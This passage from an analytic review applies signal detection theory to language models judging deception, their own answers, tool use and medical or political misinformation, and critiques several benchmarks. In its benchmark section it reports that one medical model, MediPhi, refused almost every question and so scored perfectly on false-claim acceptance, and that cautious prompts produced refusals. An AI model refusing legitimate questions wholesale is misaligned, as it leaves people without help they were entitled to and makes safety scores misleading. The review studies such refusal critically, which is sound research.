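Switching to truth-default theory lowered accuracy by 19 points on hotel reviews and raised it by 23 points on the cheating interviews, but d' hardly changed in either case. Accuracy rose on the interviews because 84% of them were honest, so a model that judged more statements honest was right more often without being better at telling lies from honest answers. Court testimony is an exception, with a noticeably lower d' for details and complications, but that result comes from only 121 statements.

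The kind of text affected d' much more than the theory did, and it also affected the truth rate. With the same prompt, based on Ekman's leakage approach, the models called 83% of the hotel reviews truthful but only 25% of the cheating interviews. Markowitz and Levine had seen a similar pattern in Gemini 1.5 Flash, which leaned towards "truthful" for opinions about friends and towards "lying" for videos of cheating interrogations. So it doesn't make sense to call a model gullible or suspicious based on a single truth rate.

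Every run in the study gave the models a theory, since even the runs without passages included a summary of one. The study therefore can't show what the models' truth rates would have been without a theory, or which theories raised them. Markowitz and Levine suggest that retrieval might help a system that checks millions of headlines by making it less trusting. But their models judged authors, not headlines, and lowering the truth rate by less than three points without improving discrimination would add false accusations as well as catch more lies.

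### Whether the text contains any clue

A low d' could mean the model is a poor judge or that nobody could tell the truths from the lies by reading them. Velutharambath and colleagues argue for the second explanation, at least for some kinds of writing. For two of their three collections, one German and one English, participants chose a statement they strongly believed and explained why. They then wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite, expecting a bonus for being convincing. Comparing the two texts removes any link between lying and factual error, because a participant's real belief could be right or wrong.

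The researchers checked dozens of features that earlier work had linked to lying, such as fewer self-references, less detail and more negative emotion. None was significantly related to deception in any of the three collections. Some were significantly related to it in four older English collections, but the relationships were weak and sometimes in opposite directions.

They also trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to tell the texts apart and so get an idea of how much usable information the texts contain. The table compares two classifiers with two language models that were given no examples, on the new English arguments and on an older collection of opinions about issues such as abortion.

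| | d', opinions | d', new arguments | Truth rate, opinions | Truth rate, new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on text features | 1.20 | 0.05 | 50% | 50% |
| Fine-tuned BERT-type model | 1.89 | −0.05 | 54% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.70 | 0.14 | 67% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.04 | −0.05 | 95% | 88% |

On the new arguments, GPT-4o-mini's d' was about zero, but no other method worked either, including programs trained on the same kind of text, so this result is not evidence of poor discernment. On the opinions, the trained model was right 83% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 55%, but much of that gap comes from GPT-4o-mini's very low threshold. Its d' was more than half the trained model's.

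A high d' can also be misleading. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that classifiers succeed on older collections by picking up incidental patterns created by how researchers gathered the texts. In the hotel collection, for example, the truthful reviews came from real review sites, while researchers commissioned the deceptive ones. A model could tell them apart by differences between the two groups of writers that are unrelated to lying.

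The new collections don't show that lies are undetectable in general, because the participants had little at stake and a persuasive essay may hide the signs of lying better than an account of events would. Velutharambath and colleagues acknowledge that how they collected the texts could explain the missing clues. Markowitz and Levine mention a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues in which language models reached nearly 80% accuracy on real court testimony but did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. A fair test of a model would report how well a trained classifier and a group of people do on the same texts.

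### How many lies a test should include

Most of these experiments use equal numbers of truths and lies, which makes a trusting respondent look less accurate than it would in ordinary life. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 was right about 54.5% of the balanced set of reviews and o3 about 67%. If only 5% of the reviews had been deceptive, and hit and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, GPT-4.1 would have been right 94.6% of the time and o3 only 74.2%. GPT-4.1 makes fewer mistakes than o3 whenever more than about 67% of reviews are honest.

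Signal detection theory gives the threshold that minimises mistakes for any mix:

c = −ln(share of truths / share of lies) / d'

With equal numbers of truths and lies, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is neutral. An excess of truths lowers the best threshold most when d' is small, because the respondent's evidence is then too weak to outweigh the odds. GPT-4.1's threshold of −1.80 would be best for its d' if about 87% of reviews were honest. That assumption isn't absurd for a model that hasn't been told the proportion of honest reviews.

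The formula gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, which is often wrong. GPT-4.1 missed 90% of the deceptive reviews, so it would be nearly useless as a filter for fake ones, however accurate it was overall. A model that screens insurance claims for a human investigator should probably flag claims more readily than one that decides by itself whether to accuse a customer of fraud.

The best evidence that some models believe too readily comes from Barkett and colleagues' third prompt, which stated that half of the reviews were deceptive. GPT-4.1 still classified 85% of the reviews as truthful (c = −1.25). An assumption that most reviews are honest can't justify that rate, and nothing in the prompt suggested that a false accusation would be worse than a missed lie. But o3 classified 56.5% as truthful and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 39%, so even models released within a few months of each other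 in 2025 ranged from too trusting to too suspicious.

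## Signal detection experiments on language models

The sensitivities and thresholds in the last section came from percentages that researchers had published for other purposes. Two studies from 2026 were designed around signal detection theory. One examines whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and the other whether a model recognises when using a tool would help. Neither uses headlines or rumours, but both are relevant here because they test the theory's assumptions on language models.

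### Confidence in the model's own answers

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small models from 2024 on 8,000 factual questions. The models were Mistral 7B, the base version of Llama 3 8B, and a version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 answers.

The evidence in this study is the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer. If the model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of .9 and .4, the logarithms are −0.11 and −0.92 and the average is −0.51. Values closer to zero mean more confidence. Right and wrong answers replace true and false claims. The hit rate is the share of right answers above some cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers above it. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves gives an ROC curve.

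Telling one's own right answers from one's mistakes, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is a different ability from judging other people's claims. A model that knows very little can get a high AUC if it is more confident in its few right answers than in its mistakes. A model that rejects nearly every false rumour can still get a low AUC if it assigns its rare mistakes the same probability as its right answers. The study does not show how well metacognitive sensitivity predicts discernment.

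*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports AUCs from similar tests on 33 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 (.806) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (.765), with up to 1,500 exam questions per model. Cacioli's small models scored between .713 and .836 on trivia at a temperature of 1. The two studies used different questions and measures of confidence, so these numbers don't show that the small models are as good at recognizing their own mistakes. A strong model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot.

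### When the two curves have different widths

The formula for d' assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. The unequal-variance model drops this assumption. Centre the wrong answers at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the right answers at μ with a standard deviation of σ. For a threshold at t, z(F) = −t and z(H) = (μ − t)/σ. Replacing t with −z(F) gives

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) z(F)

The points for different thresholds therefore lie on a straight line, called the z-ROC, with slope s = 1/σ. A slope below 1 means the evidence varies more for right answers than for wrong ones.

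Suppose μ and σ are both 1.5. A threshold at 0 gives a hit rate of .84, a false-alarm rate of .50 and a d' of 1.0. Move the threshold to 1.5, and the rates become .50 and .07 and d' becomes 1.5, although the evidence is the same as before. The measure d_a avoids this by dividing the distance between the means by a kind of average of the two standard deviations:

d_a = μ / √[(1 + σ²)/2] = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s z(F)]

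It comes to 1.18 at both thresholds. If the curves are equally wide, d_a equals d'. (Cacioli's paper prints the formula with s in front of z(H) instead, which is correct only if s is the ratio the other way up.)

Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. On the main question set, at a temperature of 1, the slopes were .57 for Mistral, .63 for the instruction-trained Llama and .78 for the base version. The slope is typically about .80 in studies of human memory. Cacioli suggests that models have learned some right answers very well and others only barely, while wrong answers are best guesses with middling probabilities.

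### Temperature as a threshold control

Researchers can shift people's thresholds by changing the payoffs. Someone who loses money for each false alarm will say "yes" less often but won't perceive any better. Temperature seems to work similarly in a model, because it changes how scores turn into answers without changing the scores. Cacioli therefore predicted, in a preregistered plan, that temperature would change c but not the AUC.

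Both moved. The table shows the values at the lowest and highest temperatures on the main question set.

| Model | AUC at 0.1 | AUC at 2.0 | c at 0.1 | c at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, instruction-trained | .738 | .809 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral | .620 | .764 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama 3, base | .751 | .857 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

The base model's AUC rose while its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. The models had not become more knowledgeable. AUC can rise as accuracy falls if the extra mistakes are easy to recognise. In a rough example, a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and has an AUC of .75. A higher temperature then turns 25 of the right answers into wrong ones with lower probabilities than any of the remaining right answers. The model now has 35 right answers and 65 wrong ones. The AUC is .75 for the original 40 wrong answers and 1 for the 25 new ones, or about .85 overall.

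In a payoff experiment, people judge the same stimulus whatever the payoffs, but here changing the temperature changes the answer being scored as right or wrong. The thresholds are also hard to interpret because the model answers every question and does not then accept or reject its answer. The criterion c therefore describes a cut-off in the analysis more than a decision by the model.

A true-or-false test keeps the claim fixed, but temperature doesn't control the threshold there either. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of .9 for 84 of 100 true claims and .1 for the other 16, while for 100 false claims it gives "true" a probability of .1 for 84 and .9 for 16. At a temperature of 0 it always gives the more likely answer, so d' is 2.0. At a temperature of 1 some answers flip at random and d' falls to 1.5. At 2 the probabilities flatten to .75 and .25 and d' falls to 0.9. In a model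 with a bias, c would also move towards zero as the answers became more random. Temperature doesn't change the order of the probabilities, so the AUC calculated from them stays the same. A tester can move the threshold by changing the cut-off instead, for example by counting a claim as judged true only if the probability of "true" exceeds .8.

Stating the stakes in the prompt comes closer to a payoff experiment. Cacioli tried prompts that encouraged bold or cautious answers, but the small models' thresholds barely moved. The cautious prompt made two of them refuse 8% to 11% of the questions and lowered their sensitivity. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, had more success with GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. In three tasks, the models classified sentences as positive or negative, as spoken or written, and as complete or missing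 a "the". Some prompts described one of the two answers as high-risk if wrong. In all three tasks, GPT-5's threshold was below −0.6 when one answer was risky and above 0.6 when the other was. The other two models' thresholds usually shifted in the right direction too.

Sensitivity did not clearly change in 23 of 27 comparisons. Three of the four clear changes were in GPT-5, and the largest was 41%. Researchers who use the prompt to move the threshold should therefore report sensitivity under each prompt rather than assume it is constant.

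### How scoring and binning changed the results

Cacioli used software to mark an answer right if it exactly matched one on a list of accepted answers or was a very similar string of characters. People checked 1,200 of the software's decisions and found that it had missed 30.1% of the right answers, often because a model had put the answer in a long sentence. In March, Cacioli argued that this lowered every score about equally and so did not affect the comparisons.

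Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, analysed the same answers along with those of a fourth model, Gemma 2 9B, and corrected the scoring in a revised version in July. The original scoring software had failed to recognise 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, because some models are wordier than others. The new rule accepts longer answers that contain an accepted one, which raised Mistral's measured accuracy at a temperature of 1 from 42.7% to 56.0%. The corrected scores still have errors that differ between models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes the general danger that a confidence measure gets credit for predicting the scorer's mistakes when both the measure and the scoring depend on an answer's length.

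The second problem was how to group the log-probabilities into bins for the ROC curve. The March study used 20 bins of equal width, which left some nearly empty. With bins that held equal numbers of answers, Mistral's d_a fell from 1.68–2.15 to 1.45–1.59, depending on the temperature. The July analysis uses eight equal-count bins and the corrected scoring.

| Model, at temperature 1 | Slope, March | Slope, July | d_a, March | d_a, July | AUC, March | AUC, July |
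|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, instruction-trained | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 1.35 | .773 | .833 |
| Mistral | 0.57 | 0.78 | 1.97 | 1.12 | .713 | .792 |
| Llama 3, base | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.45 | 1.47 | .836 | .847 |

The July figures are more believable than the March ones because they agree with one another. If the curves are normal, the d_a of 1.97 that Cacioli reported for Mistral in March implies an AUC of about .92, but the reported AUC was .713. The July d_a of 1.12 implies an AUC of .79, which matches the AUC reported in July.

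Several of the March findings no longer hold. The base model's slope is now above 1, and Gemma's is almost exactly 1, so not all models have more variable evidence for right answers than for wrong ones. The bins probably explain most of this change, since the base model's slope was already 1.18 in the earlier version of the second paper, which used the old scoring. The slope still differs between models, which is reason enough to estimate it.

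The effect of temperature is also weaker than the March result suggested. The July version measures how well a model's confidence indicates whether it is right, using a statistic that ranked the four models in the same order as the AUC. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, this statistic changed much only in the base Llama and hardly changed in the other three models. Fixed bins may have created part of the March result by grouping together the uniformly confident answers that low temperatures produce.

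The July figures also weaken Cacioli's original example of why sensitivity matters. In March, the instruction-trained Llama had a smaller calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) than Mistral, .089 against .112, but a lower d_a, so the two measures ranked the models differently. In the July figures, Llama has the higher d_a as well. The argument still holds, because a model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time has no calibration error, yet its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

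Log-probability is also imperfect evidence of truth because it partly reflects how natural the wording is to the model. Cacioli compared the log-probabilities of correct answers from the answer list with those of the models' own wrong answers. The correct answers were usually no more probable, with a d_a of about 0. When the wrong answers were chosen at random, d_a was between 1.7 and 3.4. The models do carry information about truth, but their own mistakes are fluent enough to obscure it. This is a reason for discernment tests to ask whether a claim is true and use the probability of the answer "true" rather than the probability of the claim's wording.

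### A yes-or-no test with computed answers

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models 1,880 yes-or-no questions. Each question describes a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice.

A simple rule supplies the right answers. A number v describes the state of the room, with 0 as the goal, and the tool changes it by some amount m. The evidence score is how much closer to the goal the tool brings the room:

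score = |v| − |v + m|

The right answer is "yes" if the score is above zero. Testing each of two tools in each of two rooms shows how the same knowledge leads to opposite answers.

| | Humidifier (+2) | Industrial dehumidifier (−3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (−2) | score +2, yes | score −3, no |
| Dangerously wet room (+3) | score −2, no | score +3, yes |

Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

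P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(score − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and the threshold τ is the score at which the fitted chance of a "yes" is 50%. Qwen3-8B has a slope of 0.44 and a threshold of 2.78, so its fitted chance of saying "yes" is 11% at a score of −2 and 52% at +3.

With reasoning turned off, the data were sufficient to estimate a threshold for 21 models. The threshold was positive for 18 of them, meaning they answered "yes" less often than the rule warranted. The median model accepted 47% of the helpful actions and 15% of the harmful ones, about the same rates as respondent B in the first section.

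However, the models may not be reluctant by human standards. No people took the test, and "wise" is a higher bar than "helpful". When Dong and colleagues asked whether using the tool "makes sense", the typical threshold fell by 0.87, but it stayed positive in all 16 models they tested with that wording.

The exact thresholds are also less reliable than their signs. The models answered almost the same way at a score of +1 as at +3, so their answers look more like a step than a smooth curve. For 9 of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers didn't reach 50% at any score, so their thresholds are only where the fitted curve would cross 50%. τ also behaves like c divided by d', so it shrinks when sensitivity improves even if c stays the same.

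Within this test, models seem consistent in how readily they say "yes". Models that accepted more of the harmful actions also accepted more of the actions that slightly overshot the goal, with a rank correlation of .88 across 27 models. But across 18 models, the threshold on this test had almost no correlation with the threshold (c) on two other benchmarks about when to act (−.01 and −.02) and a weak one on a third (.19). The correlation of .51 on a fourth depended on three models. Sensitivity was more consistent across tests, with correlations of .67 to .70 on three of the four benchmarks and .02 on the other. A threshold from one test is therefore poor evidence about a model's threshold on another, even when both tests use yes-or-no questions.

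A model's threshold can also change with an update. Two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters, from January and June 2025, had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10. Turning on reasoning clearly lowered the threshold in four of the Qwen models, but it improved sensitivity only in models with four billion parameters or fewer.

### Separating a threshold from a preference for a word

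A model that often answers "no" when asked "Is this claim true?" may require strong evidence before it accepts a claim, or it may be biased towards the word "no". Also asking "Is this claim false?" distinguishes these explanations. Suppose two models each judge 100 true and 100 false claims, using the first question and then the second. The table shows, for each question, how many true and false claims each model treats as true, by answering "yes" to the first question or "no" to the second.

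| | "Is it true?" (true / false claims) | "Is it false?" (true / false claims) | c, first question | c, second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50 / 16 | 50 / 16 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Model Y | 50 / 16 | 84 / 50 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Both have a d' of 1.0, and the first question alone can't tell them apart. Model X is reluctant to accept claims however the question is put. Model Y only likes to say "no", which makes it look sceptical in one wording and credulous in the other. Call the two thresholds c₁ and c₂. The calculation is then

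threshold on the evidence = (c₁ + c₂)/2

preference for "no" = (c₁ − c₂)/2

Model X has an average threshold of 0.5 and no preference for a word, while Model Y has an average threshold of 0 and a preference of 0.5. A model with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.1 would have an average threshold of 0.4 and a preference of 0.3.

Dong and colleagues applied this to 16 models, using reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" These are three of their results, on the scale of their evidence score.

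| Model | Usual wording | Reversed wording | Threshold on the evidence | Preference for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.93 | +2.19 | −0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +1.46 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | +3.24 |

Qwen3.5-27B had looked the most reluctant of the three, but almost all of that reluctance was a preference for answering "no". The same was true of three other models. The remaining twelve kept a positive threshold after the correction, though only seven did so clearly under all three reversed wordings. Reversed questions are harder to fit, perhaps because models handle negation less well, so a tester should check that d' is similar for the original and reversed questions.

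A tester can correct the bias without knowing its cause by adding a constant to the log-odds of one answer word, choosing the constant on labelled examples. With 50 examples, this improved accuracy (averaged over the two kinds of question) in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark that Dong and colleagues tried, and made none worse.

### Which word models prefer

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether five models do the same, using nine classification tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. Some questions offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". Others asked either whether the model agreed that the clause was valid or whether it disagreed. Braun found no acquiescence and concluded that, in English, models lean towards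 answering "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

The published English counts support the first conclusion better than the second. The table shows these counts as the share of 3,394 questions in which each model accepted the statement.

| Model | Chose it from two options | "Yes" to "do you agree?" | "No" to "do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
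| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% |

All the models accepted the statement less often when asked whether they agreed with it than when choosing between two options, which is the opposite of acquiescence. The statement was the first of the two options, however, so a preference for first options may have inflated the first column. A preference for the word "no" should make the last column, where "no" means accepting the statement, higher than the middle one, but it is 20 to 30 points lower in four models and almost equal in GPT-4o. Braun's percentages seem to show a preference for "no" because they compare "no" answers to the "disagree" question with how often models had picked the second option, although "no" there stands for the first. By the reversal test,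 four of the five models leaned towards "yes" or misread "disagree".

Other studies also disagree about whether models lean towards "yes" or "no". *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "no" in all the models it tested on yes-or-no questions. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) also found a lean towards "no" for plain questions, and its size depended on the combination of model and language. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". A tester therefore has to measure each model's preference rather than subtract a standard amount.

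Current commercial models still have such preferences. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models 20 moral dilemmas, asking in some versions whether they approved of an action and in others whether they opposed it. Huang also changed the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the position of the options.

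GPT-5.6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, seemed almost unbiased in the ordinary test, with a value of −0.08. With neutral labels, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a value of 0.42. A yes-or-no question can't separate this tendency from a bias for or against the word "yes", and in Luna's case the two presumably cancelled out. Averaging over both wordings removes these two biases from the threshold on the evidence, so the correction in the last section still works. But the tester can't conclude from it that the leftover bias concerns the word itself.

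### Which assumptions need checking

Sensitivity and threshold can be measured separately in language models, as in people, because doing so requires only hit and false-alarm rates. These experiments show that a model's threshold can move a long way while its sensitivity changes little. Dong and colleagues showed this most directly. They trained four models to act more readily, and the thresholds moved on all the outside benchmarks while the AUC stayed within about .012 of its starting value.

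The assumption that the curves are normal with equal variance is less safe. In one of those retrained models, Qwen3-8B, d' on a benchmark about missing information rose by 0.72 even though the AUC fell slightly. The z-ROC slope was 1.42, so moving the threshold was enough to change d' without any gain in sensitivity. A tester who has the probabilities of "true" and "false" can avoid this by plotting the z-ROC, checking that it is straight and reporting d_a or the AUC.

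Signal detection theory also assumes that the stimulus stays fixed while the threshold moves. This holds for a written claim if the model only has to judge it. But a model that reasons in writing first may write something different each time, and so judge the same claim on different evidence. Changing the amount of reasoning should therefore count as changing the respondent, not just its threshold.

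The assumption that trials are independent is the easiest to violate, because repeating a question to a model takes almost no effort. If a tester asks about each of 100 claims 50 times and the answers to the same claim correlate at .8, the 5,000 answers carry about as much information as 124 independent ones. Huang made 1.35 million calls but calculated the margins of error from at most 18 dilemmas, and Dong and colleagues likewise treated all questions about one situation as a unit. Headline tests should also treat claims that share a topic or a source as a unit.

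d' describes a model's answers, which may not reflect all the information in its activations. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six open base models and their post-trained versions. The classifiers separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, including negated statements, yet several of the base models answered questions about the negated ones poorly. Post-training fixed those answers. On a different task, telling human-written from AI-written German texts, post-training lowered d' by 0.34 on average, and the answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round. No threshold can produce a ranking worse than chance, so the fault must lie in how the model turns its internal representations into answers.

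## Tests that count how often models accept false claims

Many tests of language models on misinformation present only false claims and count how many the model accepts. These tests don't use signal detection theory, and they give a false-alarm rate but no hit rate. A very large test of this kind comes from medicine, where repeating a false recommendation could injure a patient.

### The medical benchmark

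Omar and colleagues, most of them at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York, published their test in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They gave more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and several models that developers had trained further on medical text. (The press release, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions only nine models and more than a million prompts.)

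The false claims came from three kinds of text. Doctors took real discharge notes, the instructions that hospitals write when a patient goes home, and added one false recommendation to each. In one note, they recommended cold milk to soothe bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. The other two kinds were 300 short clinical scenarios that doctors wrote for the test and common health myths from Reddit.

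The models received each case in a neutral form and in ten others, each framing the claim with a different logical fallacy. In examples given by Science-Based Medicine, a website that scrutinises medical claims, the neutral prompt asked whether a recommendation contained anything medically incorrect, and the version with an appeal to authority added that a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience fully endorsed it.

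| Text | Prompt | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All | Neutral | 32% |
| All | Appeal to authority | 35% |
| All | Slippery slope (warning of serious consequences) | 34% |
| All | Appeal to popularity | about 12% |
| Discharge notes | Neutral | 46% |
| Reddit myths | Neutral | 9% |

Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) emphasised the role of authority, but a senior clinician's endorsement raised acceptance by only three points. The gap between discharge notes (46%) and Reddit myths (9%) is much larger, but the two contained different claims. The Reddit myths were already in circulation, so the models may have seen them debunked, while doctors made up the errors in the discharge notes. Isolating the effect of clinical language would require putting the same false claim in both kinds of text. The popularity frame is better evidence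 that wording matters, because it cut acceptance by almost 20 points without changing the claims.

In Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*, GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while the small Gemma 3 4B accepted more than 60%. The medical models generally did worse than the general-purpose ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current models. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, the newer GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all eleven vaccine myths they were asked about, but this was an easy test because those myths are famous.

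### No true claims for comparison

The benchmark seems to have included no true claims as controls. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, which reproduces a text from *The Lancet*, describes all the material as containing fabricated medical information. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that every prompt contained misinformation.

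The results therefore can't measure discernment. The false-alarm rate of .46 for discharge notes is compatible with a d' of 0, if the models would also have accepted 46% of true recommendations, or with a d' of about 2.2, if they would have accepted 98%. The rate does show how often these models would let such an error through.

A low acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. MediPhi, one of the medical models, accepted none of the false claims, but Dennstädt explains that it refused to answer almost everything. Science-Based Medicine notes that Omar and colleagues could not tell whether models answered correctly because they checked the claims or because they were generally cautious.

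Results from another part of the benchmark suggest that the models are cautious in general. Omar and colleagues also asked whether each prompt contained a logical fallacy, and here the neutral prompts could serve as controls. Every model recognised more than 80% of the fallacies, but the models also reported fallacies in up to 62% of the neutral prompts. A model with a hit rate of .80 and a false-alarm rate of .62 would have a d' of only about 0.5. If models find fault as readily when asked about medical errors, they would also reject many sound recommendations.

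The original discharge notes, which lacked the false recommendations, could easily have served as controls. A harder control would replace each false recommendation with a true one in the same style, such as advice to avoid ibuprofen after the bleeding.

The effect of the popularity frame is also unclear without controls. A model told that many people support a claim may examine it more carefully, or may distrust any claim described as popular. Tests that include messages with and without misinformation make distrust a plausible explanation. In *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026), 20 models classified Portuguese messages about vaccines. Medical experts judged that two emotional, political messages were not misinformation, but 18 models wrongly flagged one and 17 flagged the other. In a test with only false messages, this reaction to tone would have raised the models' scores.

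*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested 21 models on Reddit posts about cancer, including both misinformation and legitimate posts. GPT-4o caught 98% of the misinformation, but its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flagged posts that are misinformation, was .891. If that score is for the misinformation class, about 18% of the posts GPT-4o flagged were not misinformation.

### Audits of recent chatbots

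NPR, the American public radio network, tested more recent products with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how NPR put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The questions were based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia spread between December 2025 and July 2026.

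The chatbots debunked the narratives in about three-quarters of their 180 responses and failed to challenge them in 12, or 7%. The rest presumably fell in between. The search engines failed 18 times out of 120, or 15%, but the two rates are not strictly comparable because NPR counted a search as a failure only when the relevant links on the first page offered nothing but false information. Google objected that the queries were rare and that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context.

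One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots caught the false premise. A good control would ask why Russia had shelled it, because a chatbot that disputes every accusation would pass the first question and fail the second. Some models do accept false premises. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) reports that models often answered patients' questions without correcting the false assumptions in them.

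Published fact-checks may explain part of the chatbots' success. Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of the false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. The models may have learned the fact-checkers' verdicts, but fact-checkers may also choose narratives that are easier to refute.

The results of NewsGuard's audits depend on how often chatbots refuse to answer. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that chatbots repeated false claims in response to 18% of prompts in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to 0%. Among the prompts they did answer, the rate of false claims therefore rose from 26% to 35%, an increase of 9 percentage points rather than 17. About half of the overall increase could come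 from chatbots answering questions they used to refuse.

*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond. This audit counted refusals as failures, whereas in the medical benchmark refusing gave MediPhi an acceptance rate of zero, the best possible score.

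How often chatbots repeat false claims also depends on the language of the question. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods. The chatbots repeated them 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to Chinese state media's heavy influence on Mandarin sources. That influence could reduce discernment, but the chatbots might also accept more claims of every kind in Mandarin. Testing matched true claims in both languages would distinguish the two explanations.

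### How true claims can reverse a ranking

Omar recommends that hospitals use the benchmark as a stress test and measure how often a model "passes on a lie". The argument for counting only this error is that it does the most harm, because a patient may follow a false recommendation that the model repeats. If the model wrongly questions a sound recommendation, a doctor may lose a minute checking it.

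A model that doubts everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only how often models accept false claims. Rejecting true advice can also hurt people, for example if a chatbot tells a patient that a correct instruction to keep taking a medicine is wrong. As a hypothetical example, two models each judge 100 false recommendations and 100 true ones written in the same style.

| | False accepted | True accepted | Correct overall | d' | c |
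|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 10 | 40 | 65% | 1.03 | +0.77 |
| Model Q | 20 | 95 | 87.5% | 2.49 | −0.40 |

Counting only the false claims makes P look twice as safe as Q, mainly because P rejects most claims. Q is far better at telling true claims from false ones. With a threshold strict enough to accept only 10 of the false recommendations, as P does, Q would still accept about 89 of the true ones, compared with P's 40.

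If nobody can adjust the thresholds, P may still be the better choice when falsehoods are dangerous enough. With equal numbers of true and false recommendations, P does less total harm if accepting a falsehood is more than 5.5 times as bad as rejecting a truth. If only 5% of recommendations are false, which might be more realistic for medical notes, that threshold rises to about 105 times. A hospital could reasonably believe that accepting a falsehood is that much worse for a lethal dose, but probably not for cold milk. It can't make this comparison unless it knows how many true recommendations each model rejects.

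### Immunising models against falsehoods

Alongside the medical benchmark, *The Lancet Digital Health* published a comment, *Large language models need immunisation to protect against misinformation*, by the Cambridge psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko. Van der Linden has also worked on inoculating people against misinformation.

HealthExec quotes their proposal, called inoculation prompting. Developers would fine-tune a model (train it further) on false health claims while an instruction in the prompt tells it to produce misinformation. The model should learn to associate such claims with that instruction. When users later run it with an instruction to be helpful, it should be more likely to answer truthfully or challenge false claims. A test of this prediction would also have to check that the model still accepts true claims that resemble misinformation.

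Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, tested a different form of immunisation. They paired 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with corrections from fact-checkers, and mixed them with 30,609 ordinary questions and truthful answers. They then fine-tuned four small models from 2023 and 2024 on the mixture. (A prebunk in the prompt requires no such training, and the next section covers that approach.)

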